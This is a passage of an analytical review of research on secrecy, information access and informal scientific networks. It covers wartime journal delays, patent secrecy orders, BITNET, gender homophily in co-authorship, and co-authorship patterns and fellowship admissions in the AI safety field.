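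Companies should find it easier to share information with university researchers than with competitors, because the researchers don't sell a rival product. In von Hippel's model, a company loses nothing by telling a non-competitor as long as the information goes no further. But academics earn credit by publishing, which would pass the information to every competitor. Several of the car company employees said they would be more open to sharing with academics, partly because it would help their company's reputation. Sandhaus and colleagues want universities to refuse any sharing arrangement that doesn't let them publish enough data for others to repeat the work. Some companies would then probably share less, but a university that accepted their secrecy would only add its own researchers to the people with access.

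### When firms describe their own conduct

Von Hippel could check which firm had invented something by asking its competitors, but he had no similar way to check what people told him about trading information. His interviewees insisted that they traded it deliberately and did not give it away. Managers have an obvious reason to describe a leak as a trade, and the angry sales department evidently saw one case differently. Schrader reduced this problem by asking about a single recent decision instead of general habits. He still had to infer which firms were competitors from their products and customers, because a trial of the questionnaire showed that managers were reluctant to answer a direct question about it.

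Sandhaus and colleagues found their interviewees through personal contacts and acknowledge that these people may be unusually willing to discuss company practices. If so, the typical car company may be more secretive than the interviews suggest. The interviews also reflect a Western point of view, and the researchers did not watch anyone at work.

The genetics survey is more informative because it covered both scientists who refused requests and those whose requests were refused. Only 12 per cent of geneticists said they had denied another academic's request for data about published results, while 47 per cent of those who had made requests said they had been refused. Some of the gap could arise because one scientist with a popular cell line can turn down dozens of people, but some refusers may also have forgotten or chosen not to report their refusals. Asking only about requests that scientists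 had denied would have made refusals seem much rarer.

*Open versus closed innovation* uses historical records to compare two American steel firms that tried to develop the first continuous mill for rolling wide strip in the 1920s. Armco's team in Kentucky worked in secret, while Columbia Steel in Pennsylvania made the breakthroughs after cooperating with equipment suppliers and taking independent advice. The comparison doesn't depend on either firm's opinion of itself, but Columbia was sharing with suppliers, who didn't compete with it to sell steel.

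## Natural experiments in which access to knowledge suddenly changed

Columbia Steel may have overtaken Armco because it took outside advice, or because it had better engineers. Surveys leave the same doubt about whether hearing news early helps scientists do better.

A natural experiment avoids this problem because the scientists did not cause the change in access. In an invented example, scientists who lose access to foreign journals go from 10 papers a year to 6, while scientists who keep their access go from 12 to 11. Output fell by 4 papers in the first group and by 1 in the second, so the estimated effect of losing access is 3 fewer papers a year. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The groups can start at different levels of output, because the calculation uses only the changes. But it assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had lost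 access. Nobody can observe that, though economists can check whether the two groups' output followed similar trends beforehand.

### Losing access in two world wars

After war broke out in 1914, scientists in Germany and its allies lost touch with those in Britain, France and later the United States. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the delay in journal deliveries partly from the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on journals as they arrived. Before the war, a German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 but only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott that kept Germans out of every international conference in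 1919 and still kept them out of about half in 1925.

On each side, the share of scientists' citations that went to the other side's recent work soon fell by about 85 per cent, relative to research from home. They went on citing enemy papers from before the war, so they had probably not seen the new ones, rather than refusing to cite their enemies.

Before the war, 32 per cent of American biochemists' citations to leading research went to Germany and its allies, compared with 6 per cent for American biologists. Using data on 8,734 scientists in many fields and countries, Iaria and colleagues estimated that the output of scientists who lost access to as large a share of leading research as the biochemists fell by 33 per cent relative to that of scientists who lost as small a share as the biologists. Losing access to the top 1 per cent of papers, judged by later citations, did about twice as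 much harm as losing access to the top 3 per cent.

The delay of about 16 months in 1917 matches the longest typical lead that Garvey and colleagues found in the physical sciences. The boycott is therefore some of the best evidence that being that far behind does serious harm. But the war interrupted journals, letters and visits together, so the estimate can't show how much of the harm came from losing informal channels.

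The study's main weakness is that the war also disrupted science in other ways. Students went to the front, and prominent chemists worked on poison gas. The result held when the three economists left out chemists and when they allowed for combat and deaths in each country. They also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died at an unusual rate. But scientists who relied on research from friendly foreign countries seem to have lost output too, about half as much. If there were no difference between the two losses, chance would still produce a gap this large about 14 per cent of the time. German journals were reaching Harvard almost as fast as before the war by 1927, but the fields that had relied on enemy research had still not caught up by 1930. Either a long interruption does lasting damage or something besides access was holding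 them back.

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Anyone who disclosed one risked up to two years in prison. The office lifted nearly all the orders at once on 30 November 1945, so secrecy could have lasted anywhere from a few months for an application filed in 1945 to five years for one filed in 1940. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) compared secret patents with others of the same year and technical class, and examined whether the gap between them depended on how long the secrecy had lasted.

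Among firms without government contracts for wartime research, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. Most of the difference came from citations in patents filed three or four years after the original. It then faded, which suggests that long secrecy reduced follow-on work for a few years but not permanently.

For firms with such contracts, the length of secrecy made no detectable difference. Contractors could ask permission to show a secret invention to others, especially military suppliers, so they may have had a circle of insiders who could build on it. A frontier lab that shows unpublished results to a few approved evaluators would create a similar circle, and secrecy would then mainly disadvantage people outside it.

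The secrecy orders affected small firms most. Those with fewer than 20 patents before 1940 were more likely to stop patenting in the technologies where they had received many orders, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Gross can't be certain whether they stopped inventing or just stopped applying for patents. The orders did keep the inventions secret. New technical words from the titles of secret patents hardly appeared in books until 1945, then suddenly became more common.

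Officials chose important patents to restrict, and these later received more than one and a half times as many citations as a typical patent. Comparing patents kept secret for long and short periods removes this selection bias only if officials applied the same standard throughout the war. They restricted about 25 per cent of the applications they evaluated in 1941 and 40 per cent in 1945. If this rise means they became less selective, the true effect of secrecy is larger than the estimate. The Patent Office also did not print citations on patents until 1947, so any earlier follow-on work is missing from the count.

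### A computer network and a supply of mice

BITNET, an early computer network, let academics at different universities exchange e-mail and files. It began in May 1981 with the City University of New York and Yale, and 225 institutions had joined by 1990. *Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006) examined papers in seven electrical engineering journals by authors at 270 American universities. It compared pairs of universities that had both joined BITNET with pairs in which one or neither had.

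Once both universities in a pair had joined the network, they were about 40 per cent more likely to publish a joint paper in a given year. There was no detectable change when only one had joined, as one would expect if the network caused the increase. Joint papers had not been increasing before the two universities were connected.

Agrawal and Goldfarb divided the universities into thirds by federal research funding. Collaboration increased most, by 133 per cent, between top-third and middle-third universities. This increase was largest for universities close to each other, such as MIT and Northeastern University in the Boston area. Middle-third universities also published more in total after joining BITNET, but bottom-third universities did not. In a sample of 163 of the collaborations, a significant share were between people who had once worked at the same institution, most often as professor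 and student. BITNET may have mattered most to people at modest universities who already knew somebody at a famous one.

This is a weaker natural experiment than a war because each university decided when to join. A university that was hiring ambitious young engineers might have joined for their sake, and those engineers might have collaborated more anyway. The number of papers in the seven journals also stayed roughly constant, so the study can show who took part in research but not whether the total amount of research increased.

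In *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns*, Ding, Levin and colleagues (2009) instead followed the individual careers of 3,771 life scientists at 430 American institutions. They found no significant effect of BITNET on the average scientist's output, but women published 13 per cent more after their university joined, while men's output hardly changed. Scientists at universities ranked 26th to 50th published 17 per cent more, and those at lower-ranked universities 6 per cent more. Those at the top 25 did not publish more papers, but their papers appeared in journals whose average impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal, was 11 per cent higher. No other group of universities improved on this measure.

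Both studies found that mid-ranked universities gained, but they defined "mid-ranked" differently. A university ranked 40th was in Ding and colleagues' middle group, while one ranked 40th for funding was in Agrawal and Goldfarb's top third. Together, the studies suggest that the benefits reached well down the rankings but not to the bottom.

The life science results are also less certain than the percentages make them look. Ding's team tested many subgroups, so some differences may be due to chance. They knew when each university joined but not whether a particular scientist ever sent an e-mail. The published version, *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns*, used 3,114 scientists at 314 institutions and did find a positive average effect, so the average seems to depend on the sample or method.

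Later studies of cheaper communication have also found gains for those above the bottom of the rankings. *Communication costs in science* (2024) found that citations per paper rose by over 10 per cent after an institution connected to NSFNET, a successor to the early networks, largely at middle- and top-tier institutions. *How do travel costs shape collaboration* found that lower travel costs were particularly useful to strong chemists with weak local surroundings. In *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022) found that inventors with university connections patented substantially more after BITNET arrived, mainly in new teams. BITNET therefore did more than sustain existing partnerships, though members of a new team may already have known each other.

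Sometimes outsiders need materials as well as information. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont restricted how academics could use certain genetically engineered mice. Researchers whose colleagues had made or obtained such mice could often benefit too, but those at institutions without any found the mice harder to get. In the late 1990s NIH reached agreements with DuPont that removed many of the restrictions. Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, compared later research using mice covered by the agreements with research using mice that were not.

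Research using the newly available mice increased significantly, and much of the increase came from new researchers and a wider range of topics. According to Ding and colleagues, who describe an early version of the study, citations to the original mouse papers grew faster at institutions that had never worked with the mice than at those that had.

Murray and colleagues found no decline in the creation of new engineered mice after scientists lost some control over who used them. That is encouraging, but the agreements opened up mice that scientists had already described in papers. A researcher deciding whether to share an unpublished idea has more to lose. The comparison would also overstate the agreements' effect if the mice they covered were about to become more popular anyway.

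Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern found something similar when collections of biological materials moved to public resource centres for reasons unrelated to the materials' scientific promise. Ding and colleagues report that the papers associated with those materials then drew more citations from new institutions and countries, and that researchers outside the top 50 American universities benefited more than those within them.

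### When a leading scientist dies

A star scientist may keep outsiders away from a field even when everything in it is public. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compares life-science subfields whose stars died prematurely with similar subfields whose stars were still alive.

The working paper, which covered 452 deaths, found that after a star died, the star's collaborators published far fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6 per cent more on average. These additional papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited, and many of their authors were new to the field. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long".

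This result is consistent with David's view that newcomers bring in most of the dissent a closed group lacks. But it doesn't show that the star had been wrong, because a paper can attract citations by opening a new topic without correcting an old one. After a star's death, outsiders entered only subfields where the remaining scientists were less hostile to ideas from elsewhere.

Unlike BITNET or the mouse agreements, a star's death gives outsiders no new knowledge. It removes a supervisor, a rival for grants, a likely referee and a famous name all at once, and the comparison can't show which of these had discouraged outsiders. Nor can it show whether the star ever tried to keep them out, since someone planning a career might well avoid a subject that already had a dominant expert.

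### Meetings that did and didn't happen

In late August 2012, Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting with less than 48 hours' notice. The papers were already finished or nearly finished, so the storm took away the meeting but little else. In *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, de Leon and McQuillin (2020) used a data set of 29,142 papers to compare the change in citations for that meeting with the change for one that went ahead. They estimated that presenting a paper at the conference raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points.

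According to Times Higher Education's *Tempest-tossed data show conferences' impact*, an earlier version of the study suggested that a presented paper gained 17 to 26 downloads over the next 15 months, and that the gains went to newcomers and authors from lower-tier institutions. Well-known authors draw the largest audiences, but readers could presumably find their papers without the conference.

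The Iceberg's *Lost in the Storm* describes related work on 17,468 academics, which used the same cancellation to study who wrote papers together. The findings indicated that conferences help people find more suitable co-authors, with whom they publish in higher-ranked journals.

The main limitation is that downloads and citations measure attention, and a newcomer whose paper gets 20 more readers has not necessarily learned anything that improves her next paper. The political scientists' meeting was a large conference with many newcomers on the programme, so the result also may not apply to small meetings where a chair chooses the participants.

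Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017), in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, had better control over who met whom. They ran an event for biomedical researchers interested in applying for a grant and randomly assigned them to rooms of 28 to 43 people. Two 45-minute sessions, with a break for food, gave people in the same room a chance to talk. Because the assignment was random, ambition and existing friendships could not explain a difference between pairs who shared a room and pairs who didn't.

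The probability that two researchers later applied for a grant together rose from 0.16 to 0.28 per cent if they had shared a room. This 75 per cent increase amounts to only 12 more joint applications for every 10,000 pairs. Because there were so few applications, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 112 per cent. A joint application is also only an early step towards a discovery.

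The effect was larger for researchers in the same specialty. *Collocation and Scientific Collaboration*, an earlier version of the study, also found a larger effect for pairs that included a woman and for pairs who had written papers together before. A short meeting thus helped more when people already shared a subject or a past project, which could reinforce homophily. All of the researchers worked at the same institution and could have contacted each other at any time, but that access had not been enough to bring them together.

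### Who gained and who stayed ahead

| Change in access | Less established people | People already ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of foreign research after 1914 | Below-median scientists lost much less output | Above-median scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much |
| Patent secrecy orders, 1940 to 1945 | Small firms often left the affected technologies | Large firms were less affected |
| BITNET in engineering | The middle third published more, but the bottom third did not | The top third did not publish more |
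| BITNET in the life sciences | 17% more papers at universities ranked 26 to 50, and 6% more below that | No more papers at the top 25, but in journals with 11% higher impact |
| Easier access to engineered mice | More new researchers and topics | No fall in the creation of new mice |
| Death of a star | 8.6% more papers by non-collaborators | Fewer papers by collaborators |
| Presenting at a conference | Newcomers and lower-tier authors gained downloads | Little sign of a gain in downloads |
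| Sharing a room at a grant event | Larger effect for pairs including a woman | Larger effect for previous co-authors |

Outsiders gained most clearly from the mice and the public collections, which were available to people the original scientists had never met. E-mail and shared rooms made private contact easier, so they were more useful to people who already had a former professor or a common specialty to build on. arXiv is closer to the mice than to BITNET in this respect, because a reader doesn't have to know the author.

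Electrical engineers in the bottom third of universities, which had the fewest resources, could use the same network as everyone else, but their output did not rise. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that researchers at top universities ran expensive equipment and sent the data to partners elsewhere for analysis. A university without the staff or computers to analyze the data had little to offer.

The most productive scientists seem to benefit most from access to new knowledge. This would explain why their output fell so much in the First World War, though the comparison counts papers instead of percentages, and prolific scientists had more papers to lose. It would also explain why BITNET helped top-ranked scientists publish in better journals. Opening access can therefore bring more people into a field while the same scientists continue to produce the best work.

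These results also help to distinguish an efficient group from a clique. Mid-ranked scientists published more once they had better access, so some able people had been missing out. But scientists at top universities were quick to work with them once it became easier, which suggests that distance and practical difficulty had kept them apart more than any wish to exclude. Only the study of star scientists who died points to established scientists as the obstacle, and it can't show that they obstructed others on purpose.

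## Measurements of who is left out of scientific networks

Women in the life sciences published more after their universities joined BITNET, which suggests that they had been missing useful contacts. Researchers have tried to measure such gaps directly by counting who confides in, coauthors papers with and cites whom. These counts need to be compared with what would be expected if nobody paid attention to sex, because even then nearly everyone's contacts in a mostly male field would be mostly men.

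### Expected and observed ties

*Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) reviewed research on homophily going back to the 1920s and divided homophily into two kinds. Baseline homophily is the amount that follows from a group's make-up, and inbreeding homophily is any amount above that.

Suppose that a field is 20 per cent women and everyone has the same number of contacts. If ties formed at random, we would expect 4 per cent of them (0.2 × 0.2) to join two women, 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8) to join two men, and the other 32 per cent to be mixed. The table compares these shares with invented data for 1,000 observed ties.

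| Tie between | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two women | 40 | 80 |
| A woman and a man | 320 | 240 |
| Two men | 640 | 680 |

If ties formed at random, 68 per cent of them would be same-sex, which is the baseline homophily. The observed figure is 76 per cent, and the 8-point difference is inbreeding homophily.

*An Economic Model of Friendship* (Currarini, Jackson and Pin, 2007) uses an index that James Coleman devised in 1958. The index takes the share of a group's ties that stay within the group, subtracts the group's share of the population, and divides the result by the largest value it could have. A score of 0 means that the group mixes as chance would predict, and 1 means that it has no outside ties. Each tie has two ends. In a network where women make up 20 per cent of members, they might hold 160 ends on ties to other women and 240 on ties to men. Their same-sex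 share is then 40 per cent, and their index is (0.40 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 0.25. If the men have a same-sex share of 85 per cent, their index is (0.85 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80), which is also 0.25.

With an index of 0.25, a man who told his news to one contact picked at random would reach a woman 15 per cent of the time instead of 20. If most news started with men, women would tend to hear it later.

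McPherson and colleagues warn that inbreeding homophily does not prove that anyone chose contacts by sex. Suppose a field consists of two specialties of equal size, one with 35 per cent women and the other with 5 per cent. If people chose contacts at random within their own specialty, the index for the whole field would be 0.14 even though nobody considered anyone's sex.

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gender-based homophily in collaborations across a heterogeneous scholarly landscape*, allowed for this. They took 252,413 papers from JSTOR, an archive of academic journals, and used citations to sort them into 1,450 specialties. They then shuffled the authors, nearly always within a specialty, and scored the real and shuffled papers on an index that works like Coleman's. The real papers scored 0.11 and the shuffled ones 0.05, so the make-up of specialties and teams explained nearly half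 of the homophily. If every paper had two authors, the rest would mean that about 39 in every 100 real pairs were mixed, compared with 41 after shuffling. In education the figures were 41 and 47, while in mathematics the difference could have been chance. Specialties with more women were more likely to show significant same-sex pairing, perhaps because women in specialties with very few women have hardly any other women to pair with.

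Citations are harder to interpret. *Emergence of Structural Disparities in the Web of Scientific Citations* (2026) found that in all six fields it covered, men cited men more than men's share of authors would predict. In physics, men were 86 per cent of authors but received 90 per cent of men's citations. But women physicists also cited men slightly more than men's share would predict, possibly because most of the well-known older papers are by men. *Do Network Mechanisms in Science Vary Across Research Topics?* (2026) sets out a model that could help, because it separately estimates how often authors cite women in general and how often they cite people of their own sex.

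### Whom people turn to at work

Much of the evidence on conversation and advice comes from outside science. Ibarra (1992), in *Homophily and Differential Returns*, mapped several kinds of relationship in an advertising firm. Men tended to have ties with other men in every kind. Women went to other women for friendship and support, but relied on men for access to what they needed to do their jobs.

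Men's networks will look more homophilous wherever men are the majority, so the men's pattern doesn't show that they avoided women. In the invented field above, chance alone would make four out of five of a man's contacts men but only one in five of a woman's contacts women. The women's pattern put them at a practical disadvantage, because a woman had to keep up two sets of contacts while a man could ask a friend about work.

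Rank does not seem to explain the difference. Ibarra (1997), in *Paving an Alternative Route*, studied middle managers and found that women's networks were still less homophilous than men's when she held their position and prospects constant. But Rothstein and Davey (1995), in *Gender differences in network relationships in academia*, tested her theory on university faculty and found that some of the differences between men's and women's networks favoured women. Findings from an advertising firm may therefore not apply to a physics department.

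Race divides American networks more sharply than sex does. McPherson and colleagues report a national survey in which only 8 per cent of adults with two or more confidants named one of another race, less than a seventh of what random choice would produce. At mostly White workplaces, members of ethnic minorities had more racially mixed advice networks than their White colleagues, and looked beyond their own organisation and rank for friends of their own race. A scientist who is the only Black member of a department might have to look outside it for Black friends, though these studies did not examine scientists.

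Lutter (2015) points out that nearly all earlier studies of women's networks and careers used data from a single point in time. Such studies cannot show whether a weak network holds a career back or a stalled career weakens the network. Crane's early surveys had the same problem.

### Co-authors in physics and computer science

Recent studies use joint papers as a record of who knows whom. Zappalà, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Gender disparities in the dissemination and acquisition of scientific knowledge*, simulated how news would spread among physicists who had written papers together between 1970 and 2020. Each simulation began with one physicist who knew a piece of news. Every year, each physicist who knew the news told everyone they had written a paper with that year. When the news had reached a set proportion of physicists, the researchers divided women's share of those who had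 heard it by women's share of the field.

For news that started in 1980, this ratio averaged about 0.75 among the first 1 per cent to hear, so if women made up 4 per cent of physicists, they would be only 3 per cent of that group. The gap narrowed as the news reached more people. News that started with a woman also spread slightly more slowly than news that started with a man.

To find the cause, Zappalà and colleagues kept the network as it was and reassigned the physicists' sexes at random. When they preserved only the proportion of women in each year, the gap disappeared, so women's small numbers and later arrival did not by themselves explain it. Most of the gap came back when they also preserved the difference in how many co-authors men and women had. Women may have fewer because they leave physics sooner, move between institutions less often or receive fewer invitations to join projects,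 and the simulation can't separate these explanations.

The simulation also assumes that co-authors tell each other everything, and it leaves out friends who never publish together. The researchers could not tell the sex of 57 per cent of the physicists from their names. These physicists still passed on news in the simulation, but the researchers did not count them in the results.

Computer science, which supplies many AI safety researchers, resembles the invented field. In *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities*, Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues (2025) examined joint papers by 5,670 faculty members at every doctorate-granting computer science department in the United States. About 20 per cent of the faculty members were women. The researchers kept the network fixed and shuffled the sex and race labels 1,000 times to see what chance would produce.

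Neither men nor women coauthored with their own sex more than chance would predict. White, East Asian and Indian faculty coauthored disproportionately with members of their own group. Black and Latino faculty showed no significant tendency to do so, but there were so few of them that the test might have missed one.

Women were nevertheless less central to the network on average, as were members of racial minorities and people at low-ranked departments. A researcher can therefore be on the edge of a network even if nobody prefers co-authors of their own sex. Barnes and colleagues measured centrality by closeness, which is the number of other people in the network divided by the total number of steps it takes to reach them all. In a group of five, someone who has written with all four colleagues scores 4 ÷ 4 = 1. Someone who has written with two and is two steps from the others scores 4 ÷ 6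 = 0.67.

Women had fewer collaborators and papers than men, but career stage explains at least part of the gap. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for how long each person had been publishing. Departments have hired more women in recent years, so a smaller share of women than men have had decades to build contacts.

The departments may still be partly to blame. Barnes and colleagues cite research showing that women leave American faculty jobs at higher rates than men at every career stage. A key reason was that their colleagues undervalued them, in formal assessments and in daily department life. The census counted only people who still had jobs, so it would miss women who had left because they were isolated.

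Women could have weaker networks because they are younger, work in different specialties or have jobs at different universities. The co-authorship studies vary in how well they rule out these explanations.

| Study | Seniority | Specialty | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Main comparison mixed authors from 1960 to 2011 | Compared authors within specialties | Not considered |
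| Zappalà and colleagues | Allowed for late arrival but not for shorter careers | Treated physics as one field | Not considered |
| Barnes and colleagues, number of collaborators | Allowed for years since first publication | Treated computer science as one field | Found no link between sex and a department's rank |
| Barnes and colleagues, closeness | Main comparison mixed all career stages | Treated computer science as one field | Found no link between sex and a department's rank |

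### Identical e-mails from invented students

An experiment can rule out all three explanations by sending the same message under different names. Milkman, Akinola and Chugh (2015), in *What Happens Before?*, analysed an experiment of this kind that they ran in 2010 with 6,548 professors at 259 American universities. They generally picked one professor from each doctoral programme, and added extra professors from ethnic minorities to test whether sharing a student's race made a difference.

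Each professor received one e-mail from a fictional student who planned to apply for a doctorate, was interested in the professor's research and asked for ten minutes to talk about getting involved in it. The e-mails differed only in the student's name and the requested meeting day. The researchers used 20 names, such as Brad Anderson, Claire Smith, Lamar Washington, Juanita Martinez, Raj Singh and Mei Chen, which they had tested to check that people could tell the sex and race each was meant to suggest. Half of the students asked to meet that day and half asked to meet the following Monday.

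Professors replied to 67 per cent of the messages within a week. When the student asked to meet that day, professors answered 69 per cent of White men and 67 per cent of everyone else, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the student asked to meet a week later, they answered 74 per cent of White men and 64 per cent of everyone else. The researchers think professors consider whether they have time when asked to meet that day, but whether the student is worth meeting when asked about the next week. Among professors who replied, the student's sex and race made no difference to whether they agreed to meet.

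For meetings a week away, the estimated gap in favor of White men was 25 percentage points in business, 19 in education, 11 in engineering and computer science, and 8 in the natural sciences and mathematics. White men did worse than the other students only in the fine arts. Indian and Chinese students did particularly badly overall. The gap was also larger in better-paid disciplines and at private universities.

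Homophily does not explain these results well. Women professors were not significantly more likely than men to answer women. Among the ethnic minorities, only Chinese students did significantly better with professors from their own group. The gap was also no smaller in disciplines or universities with more women and minorities. Professors of different backgrounds seem to have shared a similar preference for White men.

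Because Milkman and colleagues assigned the names at random, differences in the students' seniority, specialty or university can't explain the gap. But the e-mails did not describe the students' records. Professors may have guessed at ability, nationality or fluency in English from a name, and some might have responded differently if they had seen a good published paper. The experiment also tested how professors treat strangers at the very start of a career, which is quite different from how they decide which colleague should see a draft.

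Even so, an efficient group should give strangers a chance to show their ability, and these professors more often denied that chance to students who were not White men. A Knowledge at Wharton article on the research notes that people who can't get insider information before they apply may start too far behind to catch up.

### Changing who chooses, and what they can see

Several studies have found that meetings with more women organisers have more women speakers. *Towards diversity in science* covers six meetings of the Brazilian neuroscience society, where women made up 59 per cent of speakers in symposia chaired by women and 26 per cent in those chaired by men. Women were 57.5 per cent of the society's senior members, so only the women chairs had chosen speakers roughly in proportion to the membership.

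*Speaking Up and Speaking Out* reports a similar pattern at a congress of Australasian surgeons between 2013 and 2018. The odds that an invited speaker was a woman were about three times as high when a woman convened the section as when a man did. For example, if women made up 20 per cent of the speakers that men invited, they would make up about 44 per cent of those that women invited.

Specialty could explain much of this, because the organiser of a session on a subject that many women study will invite many women even if she ignores sex. *Proportion of Female Speakers at Academic Medical Conferences* handles this problem better by adjusting for the proportion of women in the specialty and region. Women were 30 per cent of the speakers at the 98 conferences it examined, and conferences with more women on their planning committees still had more women speakers after the adjustment. However,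 a society that cares about balance may both put more women on its committees and tell those committees to invite more women.

Factors other than the share of women among organisers also affect the share among speakers. Sardelis and Drew (2016), in *Not “Pulling up the Ladder”*, compared the conferences of two American societies. At conservation biology conferences, women were 36 per cent of symposium organisers and 32 per cent of speakers. At conferences on fish, amphibians and reptiles, they were 19 per cent of organisers but 28 per cent of speakers.

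*Gender equity at scientific events* found that women gave 45 per cent of the invited symposium talks at three evolutionary biology congresses in 2017, more than their estimated share of the field. Organisers whose symposia had more women speakers tended to be more likely to answer the researchers' questionnaire, so asking organisers how they chose their speakers may give too favourable a picture.

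These findings seem to conflict with the e-mail experiment, in which women professors did not favour women. This may be because the professors were answering strangers, while organisers mostly invite people they know or have heard of. If women organisers know more of the women in their field than men do, they will invite more women even without preferring them to men. In that case, changing who writes the invitations to a closed workshop could change who attends, even if it did not help people whom none of the organisers had met.

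An open call for applications might help people who are left out of scientific networks, though chairs may still pick applicants whose names they know. Women's share of participants rose at the Gordon conferences, which take applications, but the number of women in science was also growing, so the rise is weak evidence about how fairly chairs chose.

Hiding the names would prevent this. Barnes and colleagues cite a study by Hultgren and others, in which applicants from lower-ranked institutions had more success when reviewers couldn't see where they worked. The chair of a Gordon conference could likewise read poster abstracts without seeing names or institutions. Blind selection would work less well for a group that exchanges unpublished drafts, because on David's account its members need to know who a newcomer is to check whether she can keep a confidence.

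Barnes and colleagues propose creating the missing contacts. A fellowship could pay for a researcher from a racial minority at a lower-ranked department to spend a semester with a research group at a leading department. They simulated the fellowship by adding one link between each such researcher and a randomly chosen member of a top department. Every researcher's closeness rose. A statistical model also predicted that those who got the link during their doctorates would find jobs at higher-ranked universities.

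Closeness was certain to rise, since an extra link can only shorten the paths between people. The prediction about jobs depends on the assumption that good connections lead to good jobs, but able students may attract both well-connected co-authors and job offers. Researchers may also be harder to connect in practice than in a simulation. At the grant event that Boudreau and colleagues ran, sharing a room led to very few extra joint applications. A semester of shared work is a much stronger intervention than an evening's conversation. A funder could measure its effect by awarding the fellowships by lottery and following the careers of everyone who entered.

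## What is known about informal networks in AI safety

AI safety researchers rarely record who showed them a draft or warned them that an experiment had failed. But their papers list coauthors, fellowships publish their entry requirements, and some current and former lab employees have described what their companies hold back. This evidence shows fairly well who works with whom, but not how much sooner insiders learn things than outsiders do.

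### Who writes papers with whom

*What holds AI safety together?*, by two doctoral students at Columbia University, maps co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Over 95 per cent of the authors belonged to a single component, meaning a chain of joint papers connected any two of them. Long author lists are much of the reason the field looks so close-knit. The papers averaged at least nine authors, and everyone on a paper counts as connected, so a single shared author is enough to join all of them to the component. Like the chains of names that Crane traced among rural sociologists, a chain of co-authors is also only a route that news could take.

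The students also scored authors by betweenness, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. Fewer than 10 per cent of authors had several affiliations across their papers, but they made up over 60 per cent of the highest scorers. Most had changed employers in mid-career, often moving between universities and companies. Productivity may explain some of this, since people who write more papers have more chances to list a second employer and to connect other people.

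Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the top three producers of the papers, but elite universities had more ties to other well-connected institutions. The students called the labs "surprisingly insular" and compared the field to a trading zone, where institutions exchange knowledge, money and computing power but stay independent.

Readers who commented on the study doubted that 200 papers were enough. One pointed out that MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, had alone contributed to about 185 papers. Such programmes use mentors from companies, but the fellows may list their universities as their affiliation, so universities could look more central than they are. The students agreed to check this. Another reader objected that the students had built the sample partly from reading lists that reflect one community's view of which work is important. The students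 replied that any hand-picked sample reflects somebody's opinion, and that choosing papers by keyword could distort the picture of such a varied field. They planned to compare their results with a larger sample.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* uses a larger sample of 2,328 safety papers, which a language model picked out from the 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026. Google DeepMind staff appeared on 107 of the safety papers, but DeepMind led only 42. The study's compilers more readily named a university or non-profit as the leader than a company, so 42 is probably too low. Still, DeepMind's researchers seem to work with outsiders more than the smaller study implies.

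Most people who now publish on safety at these conferences may have little connection to the network the students mapped. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a detectable tie to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The compilers estimate that they missed about a tenth of such ties, and counting conference papers also leaves out the blog posts and reports in which much safety research appears.

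Joint papers also can't show which beliefs people share. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They trace its ideas to the study of existential risk, to longtermism, which gives great weight to people in the distant future, and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Members meet these ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student who joins a university reading group, takes a job at a lab because of it and follows new research on the forums could share the community's assumptions and hear its news without writing a paper with anyone in it. But Ahmed and colleagues defined the community by its ideas, so their description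 may not fit the many conference authors who have no tie to it.

### How a newcomer gets in

MATS is one of the main ways into these networks. It had 98 fellows and 57 mentors in summer 2025, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*, and now places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors at a time. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* lists researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the mentors. Fellows spend ten weeks on a project with a mentor who may know a good deal of unpublished work, so they can pick up tacit knowledge as well as contacts. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a magazine article from late 2025, reports that applications had risen about twentyfold in three years and that the admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's.

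*Applying to MATS* describes a general application followed by reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, which vary by mentor. A stranger can do well on a test, but a reference counts for more if the reader knows the person who wrote it. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* explains that each mentor's stream reviewed its own applications until the programme introduced a central review in summer 2026. Central review may make personal acquaintance matter less. To find out, MATS could compare the admission rates of applicants who have similar test scores but different connections.

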